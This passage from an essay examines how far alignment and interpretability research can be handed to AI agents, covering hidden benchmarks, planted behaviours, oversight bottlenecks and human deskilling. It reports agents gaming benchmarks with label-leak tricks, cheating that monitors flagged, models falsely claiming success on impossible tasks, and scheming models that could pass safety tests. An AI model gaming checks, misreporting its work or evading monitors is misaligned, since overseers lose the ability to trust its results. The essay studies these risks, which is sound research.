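Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each alignment failure hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the method with the best visible score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden scores to choose which methods to test further, so the hidden benchmarks were no longer a neutral test. They used simulated conversations for the final test, and the chosen methods improved behaviour in almost every case.

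An interpretability researcher can hold back prompts, or a whole model, from the agent in the same way. This catches explanations that fit only the examples the agent studied, but not those that predict well for the wrong reason. For example, an explanation might match how an attention head behaves in every available text but miss what the head contributes to the output.

Hidden tests and monitors also guard against deliberate cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in roughly 2% of 1,601 methods, and they reported none of those methods. The true rate could be higher, because they counted only what an AI monitor flagged and a second review confirmed. They also note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the same monitors might miss more cheating if an agent tried harder.

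### Planting the answer

Researchers can check an agent's finding if they already know the right answer. They can train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then ask an agent that doesn't know about the behaviour to find it. They can also build a small network to carry out a program they wrote, so they know exactly how it works.

Physicists did something similar with the much larger detectors that succeeded Weber's bars. According to Collins, they twice secretly inserted a fake signal into the data so that the scientists analysing it could practise for a real one. The scientists still couldn't work out by calculation alone what the data meant, because their analysis depended on assumptions they had to agree on.

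Collins's objection to Weber's test pulses applies here. A planted behaviour may differ from one that develops during ordinary training, just as an electrical pulse may differ from a gravitational wave. For example, a behaviour that researchers add in a short final stage of training might be easier to find. An agent that misses a planted behaviour is clearly unreliable, but an agent that finds it could still miss a behaviour that developed naturally.

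Researchers can measure how often an agent misses something by planting behaviours in a model for it to find. An agent that reported everything would do well on this test, so researchers also need to measure how often it reports something that isn't there. They can do this by running the agent on an untrained network, the control that Méloux and colleagues recommend.

### What still needs a skilled reader

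Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck for research agents. The experts who worked with Bai and colleagues took an average of 2.2 hours to check each project. If agents completed 100 projects overnight, one expert working at that rate would need 220 hours, or five and a half working weeks, to check them. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour per project, and many copies could run at once.

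The backlog may do less harm in research than in software. Goodfire points out that unreviewed code can leave a program that nobody understands, while an unreviewed experiment doesn't stop anyone from working on related questions. That is true as long as nobody relies on the result. When agents share findings in a forum, as Anthropic's agents did, later agents may build on a mistaken finding before a person has read it.

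Running several agents on one question is a weaker check than it might seem, because agents that share a model may also share its errors and its memory of published papers. Goodfire treats agreement between agents as replication, but that agreement may be as uninformative as the Glasgow group's repeated low readings for sapphire.

Some checks need little human skill. Software can rerun code, keep test data hidden and compare a plan with what the agent did. It can also trace some numbers to their source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does the tracing, and human readers agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it could certify only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the rest were also correct, so a person still had to check them.

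People are still needed to judge what a result means. One of the 20 problems that only the human experts found was an agent's claim that a neuron's effect was +0.13 across a set of tasks, when the figure came from the translation task alone. MechEvalAgent also sometimes accepted that a finding generalised because the early layers of another model played a similar role, which the experts considered too shallow.

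Tan says that human reviewers also disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise, and that nobody yet knows how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself. The human experts in Bai and colleagues' study were three of its own authors, and only one of them checked each project. The study therefore measured how often the agent agreed with an expert, but not how often two experts would have agreed. If several outside experts reviewed the same projects, their reviews would show how much of the disagreement is due to the agent.

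## Which parts of alignment research can be handed to agents?

People can check only a small part of what research agents produce, so the easiest work to hand over is work that software can check. Both of Anthropic's studies of automated alignment researchers propose dividing the work along these lines. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks for an alignment failure, agents search for methods that improve the scores, and people then refine the most promising methods.

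This arrangement lowers labour costs. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage. Wen and colleagues care more about researchers' time, because an hour spent on a well-specified problem can't be spent on a vaguer, riskier one, where they think human judgement is needed most.

### Judgement moves into the test

Building a test that agents can't exploit was hard. In the April study, the agents had to train a strong model using a weak model's labels. One dataset contained right and wrong solutions to coding problems. Wen and colleagues balanced the two at every level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the label from how hard the problem was. They also collected solutions from several language models, so that one model's style wouldn't reveal the label.

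The agents got around this by grouping the solutions by the model that had probably written them, then working out which groups were more often correct. On the maths dataset, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. Both tricks raised the score without revealing how to learn from a weak teacher. Wen and colleagues stopped using these two datasets for the search and kept them only to test finished ideas.

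Limiting how often agents could check their scores suppressed the tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents chose their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks.

A high score couldn't show the problem, so someone had to look at how the agents got it and decide that it no longer measured the right thing. Chen and colleagues put similar knowledge into their benchmarks for jailbreaks. They disguised harmful requests by adding a string of text designed to confuse the model, asking it to play a role, or rewording the request. A method that works against only one disguise scores badly, but the researchers had to know which disguises to include.

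*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the August study with a narrower title, notes that researchers must also select benchmarks again for each model, because the old tasks are too easy for more capable models. Choosing a bad benchmark does more harm than choosing a bad method, which wastes only one experiment, because the benchmark can misdirect a team of agents across all 150 methods it tries.

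### The argument that automation could produce false confidence

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong evidence that an AI system is safe. Their argument doesn't depend on sabotage, because they assume that the agents aren't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).

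The argument is against a plan in which each generation of agents helps researchers decide whether the next generation is safe. Each round ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. The argument has five steps.

1. The plan works only if each assessment is accurate. An assessment that reports low risk is worthless if the real risk is high.
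2. Accurate assessments require judgements that people can't reliably check. Nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge what the results say about the model they care about, and combine evidence from many studies.
3. The research will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss, whether people or agents do it. If people train agents by approving good work, the agents will learn to repeat the reviewers' mistakes.
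4. Agents' errors are probably harder to spot than people's. Training for approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Agents also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model being tested can see it. They produce more work than people can review carefully, and may one day rely on arguments that no person can follow.
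5. Trial and error can't fix the mistakes in time. If an assessment is too optimistic, a company may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

Mathematics shows how trial and error normally helps. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated results on October 6 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error also affected work that depended on it, but a wrong proof in a public archive does little harm in a day.

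An example with invented numbers illustrates the difficulty of combining evidence. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. A model that isn't scheming would pass all ten of their tests, while a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, a scheming model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so ten passes lower the estimated chance that the model is scheming to about 0.1%.

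Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a mistaken assumption, such as a wrong theory of why models behave as they do, that would let a scheming model pass every time. Ten passes then leave the risk at about 9%, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would hardly lower it. Every result could be correct and the overall assessment would still understate the risk by a factor of about 90. Agents that share a model and training data are likely to share assumptions too.

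### How convincing is it?

Chen and colleagues reply that their agents work on a comparatively safe kind of problem, because whether a fix works is measured by an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. This is a good answer for choosing between methods, but it doesn't cover judging what a benchmark score implies about a released model, which is where Bowkis and colleagues expect the trouble. In the version of the study with the narrower title, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks only approximate misalignment in real use and that their results may not extend to open-ended research.

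The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. For an early stage of automation, Bowkis and colleagues give people the same jobs as Anthropic's researchers do, including setting the targets and weighing the evidence. They worry more about what comes later. If writing tests becomes the slowest part of research, companies will want agents to write those too. Any flaw in an agent's test would then carry over into all the research that uses it.

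Another objection is that human researchers also make undetected errors. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and give the example of nineteenth-century physicists who believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They give reasons to expect agents to be worse, but no measurement showing that reviewers miss more errors in agents' work. They cite evidence of bad behaviour on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. But those cases were caught, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are currently easy to catch.

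The critic agent MechEvalAgent caught problems that human experts had missed, which suggests both that people overlook a lot and that agents can help with reviewing.

A more ambitious option is to train agents to make the difficult judgements well. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to the weak-teacher problem would let people train agents for work that nobody can score. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two such approaches.

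The first is to train agents on a related task that people can check, and to rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will have learned only how models behave on bad tests. Someone would need to be able to judge the new tests to find out whether the skill carried over.

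The other approach, called scalable oversight, makes the hard judgement easier to supervise, often by dividing it into smaller questions. In a debate, two agents might argue until a person only has to judge one decisive point. Some of the smaller questions would still need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model says about a large one. Existing methods also assume that the answers are easy to combine, which isn't true of uncertain answers that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues still think dividing the question would help if people judged the parts more reliably than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true.

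Researchers could measure some of this now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the models' training data ended, so that the answers are known. They also propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with an agent's help. If the second team found nearly all the errors, the fourth step of the argument would look much weaker.

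### From small models to Claude

Anthropic has tried its automated researchers' work on its own production models twice, with very different results.

In April, Wen and colleagues tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 78% of the performance gap on small models. It compares the weak teacher's labels with the strong model's own preferences, estimates which labels are wrong, and trains on corrected ones. On Sonnet 4, the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

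The immediate cause was that the model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those preferences badly, because the model had to answer A or B without reasoning first. They also tried only one method, and not the best one, so the result is weak evidence about the agents' other ideas. But it resembles an earlier failure, in which a method that did well on maths did badly on code. That method also relied on the strong model's own predictions, which were much less accurate on code. Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

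In August, Chen and colleagues had an agent work on a production model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a copy saved before the model was finished) and had it train the copy to reduce the ten alignment failures in their study. After training on about 2,400 examples, the copy's alignment scores were close to those of the released Opus 4.8. Published pipelines for open models use 100 to 1,000 times as much data in their alignment stages.

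This is impressive, but the comparison covers only the ten failures the agent was trying to fix. A released model has to behave well in many other situations, and the larger datasets in other pipelines serve broader aims. Chen and colleagues call it an early study and say the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. They also didn't test whether improvements from their agents' methods survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That matters for an early checkpoint, which a developer would normally keep training.

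The two attempts don't show that agents improved between April and August, because the tasks were so different. An agent that works on the final model doesn't need its method to transfer from a smaller one. In the August study, methods developed on small models kept their benefits on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is some evidence of transfer, but even the largest model had only 14 billion parameters. A better test of whether agents can do this job would be an audit of the trained Opus checkpoint by people who didn't know which ten failures the agent had targeted.

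### Success rates at OpenAI

Evidence from everyday research covers a wider range of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) describes how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where they are still unreliable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeed without human help.

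| Task | Period in 2026 | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |
| Any task that would take a person 2–4 hours | October (March) | 46% (23%) |
| Any task that would take a person 4–8 hours | October (March) | 35% (13%) |

Agents do not always do best on the tasks that are easiest to check. They had a much lower success rate at writing serving code than at monitoring, even though an engineer can test whether the code runs, how fast it is and whether the model still gives the same answers, while a missed warning might not come to light for days. The coding tasks may have been longer or harder, and an agent that watches a healthy training run may succeed just by reporting that nothing is wrong. OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement since March may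 come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

The way OpenAI measures success also limits what the figures can show. For its previous report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge agents' sessions and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. If the November report did the same, its figures leave out tasks on which nobody could tell whether the agent had succeeded, which are the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

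There is little other evidence on such tasks. The September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced, but plans are shorter than code, so this share would be small in any case. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

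Checkability may be a better guide to how much harm agents' failures do than to how often agents fail. Suppose agents attempt 100 coding tasks and fail at 75, but tests catch 95% of the failures. About four bad results get through. If they attempt 100 interpretation tasks and fail at only 20, but reviewers catch half of the failures, ten get through. (These figures are invented, apart from the 25% success rate.) A laboratory could therefore sensibly delegate the coding and keep the interpretation for its own researchers, even though agents fail at coding far more often.

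### Sorting interpretability tasks

Interpretability research includes tasks from both ends of this range. Even the most checkable ones leave something for a person to decide.

| Task | What can settle it | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a published patching experiment | Whether the numbers match | Whether the original experiment was sound |
| Find a behaviour that researchers planted | The researchers know the answer | Whether natural behaviours are as easy to find |
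| Make a probe more accurate | Labels on new data | Whether the labels capture the right concept |
| Group attention heads that do the same job | How little the output changes when they are swapped | Whether the swap misses something important |
| Explain what a component does | Partly, predictions on new inputs | Which inputs matter, and how much detail is enough |
| Choose which behaviour to explain | Nothing at the time | Whether the answer would be useful |
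| Decide whether internal evidence shows that a model is safe | Nothing before release | How far to trust the methods, and how independent they are |

Agents are well suited to searching for planted behaviours, because researchers can score them on hundreds of these behaviours and let them improve their methods overnight. Agents are also well suited to improving probes. Given a dataset of honest and deceptive answers, they could try many layers, training methods and ways of combining tokens, and researchers could use a hidden test set to find which worked best.

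The labels are the weak point when a deception probe is graded by its score. If every deceptive answer in the dataset comes from a role-play and every honest one from an ordinary conversation, a probe could score perfectly by detecting role-play. An agent that sees only the score has no reason to suspect this. A researcher can make the task gradable again by adding honest role-plays to the test, but she has to think of that explanation first.

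The agents' successful probe method from April shows how much they can achieve when they have a score but no explanation. The agent searched the activations for a direction that might separate right answers from wrong ones, without using any correct labels. This method can divide the answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is right, so the agent chose the labeling that agreed with the weak teacher more often.

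For that purpose, nobody needed to know what the direction represented. It might have tracked quality or something that usually accompanies it, such as a confident tone. Someone using the same probe to detect lies would need to know which it tracked, because a probe for confidence would not detect a confident liar.

Deciding what counts as an explanation is harder to turn into a test. One possible test comes from Sharkey and colleagues, who say an explanation should let researchers predict a network's behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. But the most widely used prediction score favours short descriptions over careful ones. Testing explanations against a practical goal avoids this problem, and Google DeepMind's team now prefers to test its insights that way. How much an explanation must cover depends on the goal, though. Researchers who want to remove a harmful behaviour may need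 only a rough account of where it comes from, while those who want to rule out hidden goals need to know what else the same components do. An agent can be graded on either goal, but somebody has to choose it first.

Restricting agents to gradable goals would also have drawbacks. Some of the most useful findings from sparse autoencoders were things nobody was looking for, and no one can write a test for those in advance. Because agents are so cheap to run, the measurable parts of the field could also grow much faster than the rest. A safety assessment might then cite dozens of excellent probes that all rely on the assumption that a model represents deception in a form a probe can read. Bowkis and colleagues give shared interpretability techniques as an example of an easily noticed correlation, but someone still has to estimate how likely the shared assumption is to be wrong.

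## Will human overseers keep the skill they need?

If agents take over the work that software can check, people will be left with the remaining judgements. Today's overseers learned to make those judgements by running experiments, fixing bugs and reading plots, and agents are taking over those tasks first.

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the decay of an existing skill through long disuse. Each decision to delegate may be sensible on its own, and the harm comes from making many of them. Newcomers, by contrast, may never acquire the skill.

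A researcher who has made hundreds of patching heatmaps knows to ignore the bright spot that appears at the final token in every model. If an agent starts making the heatmaps and sends her a short summary, she can rely on that experience for a while, but a newcomer who starts with the summaries has no such experience to rely on. Goodfire expects researchers at every level to take on more of the duties of a principal investigator, the person who runs a laboratory. A first-year researcher could then be supervising kinds of experiments she has never run.

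### The hardest task gets the least practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Physical skills fade without use, and people struggle to recall knowledge they seldom need, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a process may control it no better than an inexperienced one. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Operators also have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.

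Even highly motivated people can't closely watch a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

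Some of this doesn't apply to research, because a reactor operator may have seconds to act, whereas a researcher can spend a week rechecking an experiment. Bainbridge's point about background knowledge applies better. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer who opens an agent's finished report hasn't followed the experiment, so she doesn't know which odd results came up during it. Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is out of control. An agent can similarly hide a problem by working around a bug without reporting it.

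### Could a whole field forget?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that a profession can lose a skill even when its documents survive. They thought that if weapons design stopped for perhaps two generations, a country that had kept all its diagrams and instructions would still have to partly reinvent the bomb.

The evidence in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* includes interviews with nearly 50 current and retired members of weapons laboratories. Weapons designers used programs of up to a million lines, but the programs left out some of the physics. The designers considered a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25% of it. They learned how far to trust the programs by comparing predictions with nuclear tests, and senior designers passed this judgement on to younger ones as they worked together. One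 interviewee said a new designer took five years to become useful. Another had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook and failed, because it was "too dynamic".

A nuclear test mostly gave an overall result, so several models could fit it equally well. One designer warned that a model that fit the result could still be completely wrong in other circumstances, and that nobody would know which ones. Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when an explanation predicts an attention head's behaviour well on every prompt they have tried.

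The interviewees had reasons to emphasise their own experience, since some were fighting a ban on nuclear testing and their jobs depended on the outcome. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and accept that simpler bombs may need less judgement. The history of other countries' programmes is better evidence. Soviet and British scientists both began by trying to reproduce an American design and ended up doing something closer to reinventing it. But the main claim is still a forecast, because it concerns a two-generation halt in the laboratories' work that hasn't happened.

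Interpretability researchers would probably regain their skills faster after a break, because their experiments take minutes and nobody is trying to ban those experiments. They would stop practising only because it seemed a waste of time.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known field study of deskilling concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool, which was switched on only on some days, marked possible growths on the screen. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

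The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

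Other things changed at the same time, though. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists, so the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths, and that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

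One of the study's own figures raises another doubt. On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was still below the 28.4% they had managed before they had the tool. Busier clinics or different patients may have lowered both of the later figures. (The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be chance.)

The doctors had 27 years of experience, and three months is a short time to forget a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated, focused and responsible when they had to decide without AI. If so, they lost attention rather than ability and might recover it quickly, but until then the effect on patients would be the same. A researcher who expects a critic agent to catch mistakes could start to read less carefully for the same reason.

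A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), had a more encouraging result. It covers three years at a single centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved both with and without the AI, while those who started with low rates didn't improve significantly.

In one case, people who relied on older software seem to have actually forgotten skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks.

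To measure deskilling properly, researchers need to know how people would have performed if they had never had the tool. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect this way:

skilling effect = unassisted performance after repeated AI use − unassisted performance at the same time with no AI use

A negative number means deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who worked without the tool during the same months, so they used the doctors' earlier results as the baseline.

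### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) did have a comparison group. In the study, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, which supported the research, reports average scores of 50% for the group with AI and 67% for the group without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

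They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix bugs again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
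| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The programmers who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI. But the groups were very small, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better learners. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so the trial didn't measure how much people remembered later.

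More than half of the participants had at least seven years' coding experience, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So experience didn't protect people learning something new. The trial didn't test whether experts lose skills they already have, but it may apply to senior interpretability researchers because their methods change quickly. Someone who knows activation patching well could let an agent run every experiment with a newer method, such as natural language autoencoders, and never learn how that method fails.

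### Later studies

More evidence appeared during 2026, most of it about learners. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that in randomised experiments in mathematics and reading, people gave up sooner and did worse on their own after brief help from AI. A study of 26,811 Chinese secondary students estimated that after they adopted AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. An earlier experiment found neither harm nor benefit once the help ended.

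*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles, let them ask an AI for help with more puzzles, and then tested them alone again. People learned less when the help replaced their own reasoning. That fits the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's table, though again the participants chose how much help to ask for.

The closest evidence on highly skilled people comes from *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, a pattern of practice that suggested reliance on AI was associated with slower improvement. There was no such association among users who had made the rosters for two leading contests, the ICPC for universities and the IOI for schools. One explanation is that the people who qualify are those who use AI to practise more, rather than to do the practice for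 them. This is only a correlation, but it suggests heavy AI use needn't hold back strong performers, at least when they expect to be tested without it.

### Can people judge work they don't do?

Overseers might not need to run experiments. Laboratory heads, journal reviewers and funding panels regularly judge work they couldn't do themselves. Harry Collins and Robert Evans attribute this to interactional expertise, the fluency that comes from long conversation with specialists.

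Collins, Evans and colleagues tested the idea with an imitation game. A judge who has a particular ability puts written questions to two hidden people, one who has it and one who is pretending, and tries to tell them apart. *Experiments with Interactional Expertise* (2006) reports that judges had trouble spotting colour-blind people who pretended to see colours normally, but easily spotted people who pretended to have perfect pitch. Colour-blind people have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, while few of us have spent much time among people with perfect pitch.

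Collins also took the test posing as a gravitational wave physicist. He and a real physicist answered the same seven questions, and nine specialists read both sets of answers. Seven of the specialists couldn't tell which was which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

These results are impressive, but they show only that somebody can talk like a specialist. An overseer has to notice when an experiment has gone wrong. People twice tried to learn to build a TEA laser from somebody who knew the details but had never built one, and they failed both times. Judging is easier than doing, though, for experiments as well as lasers.

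A more serious difficulty is that Collins learned from physicists who were running experiments. On his account, one person can learn a community's language without sharing its practice, but the language itself comes from the practice. If nobody ran experiments any more, people could go on talking about suspicious plots for years, but they would have no new experience to correct what they said. Collins similarly told Physics Today that online conferences work reasonably well among people who already know one another, but that newcomers lack this advantage.

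Agents would still be running experiments, so overseers could try to learn from them instead, by reading their logs and asking questions. This might preserve some of the overseers' judgement, but they would be learning what a suspicious result looks like from the systems they are supposed to check, and would probably pick up the same blind spots. Keeping some human practitioners therefore seems worthwhile, even if agents do nearly all the work. A small number may be enough. One interviewee estimated that the United States had only about 50 good nuclear weapons designers in the late 1980s.

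### Asking authors to explain their papers

Theoretical computer scientists already receive papers whose authors may not understand them. For its 2027 edition, STOC, a leading conference in the field, requires a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it did this because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Each author may submit at most five papers, which appear on a public list under the author's name. Reviewers still have many videos to watch, because the list had 1,665 entries in November 2026, compared with about 800 submissions for earlier editions.

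In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, made a related argument in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they consider solutions a proxy for understanding, the real goal.

Requiring the video seems sensible, and making it takes an honest author little effort. But it mostly tests whether she can talk about a finished result, which is close to what the imitation game tests. She might do well and still be unable to find a mistake in the next paper.

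Losing understanding also does less harm in mathematics than in interpretability research. Software can check a formal proof line by line, so mathematicians can know a theorem is true even if its author can't explain it. No program can check a claim about what an attention head does in this way, so researchers need to understand the experiment to find out whether the claim is right.

### What it costs to stay in practice

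*AI as Teammate* says deskilling is straightforward to remedy in principle, because people only have to resume the practice they gave up. No one knows whether this works well enough. Yuichi Mori, a researcher on the colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution" yet.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. An interpretability team could similarly do one day of research a week without agents. At the rates in Anthropic's August 2026 study, eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200, which would pay for 300 hours of agent work. The team would notice that cost every week but might not see the benefit for years, so it could easily drop the habit when facing a deadline.

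People may also break a rule to work without AI. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, which included stricter warnings, about 25% did. A team could make the rule easier to follow by applying it only to the most instructive work. Judging by the quiz, that includes finding out why something failed. Typing routine code probably teaches an experienced researcher very little.

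Predicting results takes much less time than running projects. Before opening an agent's report, a researcher would write down the results she expects and how confident she is. With ten reports a week, she would make about 500 predictions a year, whereas she might see only four of her own projects succeed or fail. The record would also show whether her judgement was getting worse. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the easiest kind of harm to notice, because earlier assessments show what a person could once do, but interpretability researchers have no such assessments of their judgement.

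If the agent's report is wrong, this exercise would lead the researcher to mark a good prediction as a mistake, and over time she might learn to expect whatever agents tend to report. The exercise should therefore include some reports that somebody has already checked.

Checked reports would be especially useful for training juniors. A junior could look for the errors in an old agent project, then compare her list with the experts' list. Bainbridge similarly recommended simulators because they let a trainer present rare faults that the trainee doesn't know about. But she warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than particular responses. The MechEvalAgent experts needed 2.2 hours per project, so a set of 50 cases would take about 110 hours of expert time. The set would also go out of date as newer agents made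 different mistakes.

A laboratory could also add some of these cases, unannounced, to its ordinary reviews to measure how many errors its overseers miss. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a plant's computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Reviewers of research agents would probably benefit from trusting the agents less, but checking planted errors would use some of their scarce time.

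Bainbridge also suggested that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods they can follow and work at a pace they can follow, even when a faster way exists. A team that held its agents to this would lose some of the speed it wanted from them.

Keeping reviewers skilled is unlikely to take less effort as agents improve. A reviewer who finds an error in every third report gets plenty of practice from her ordinary work, but if only one report in a hundred contains an error, nearly all of her practice has to come from training. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems in industrial plants might need the greatest investment in training their operators.
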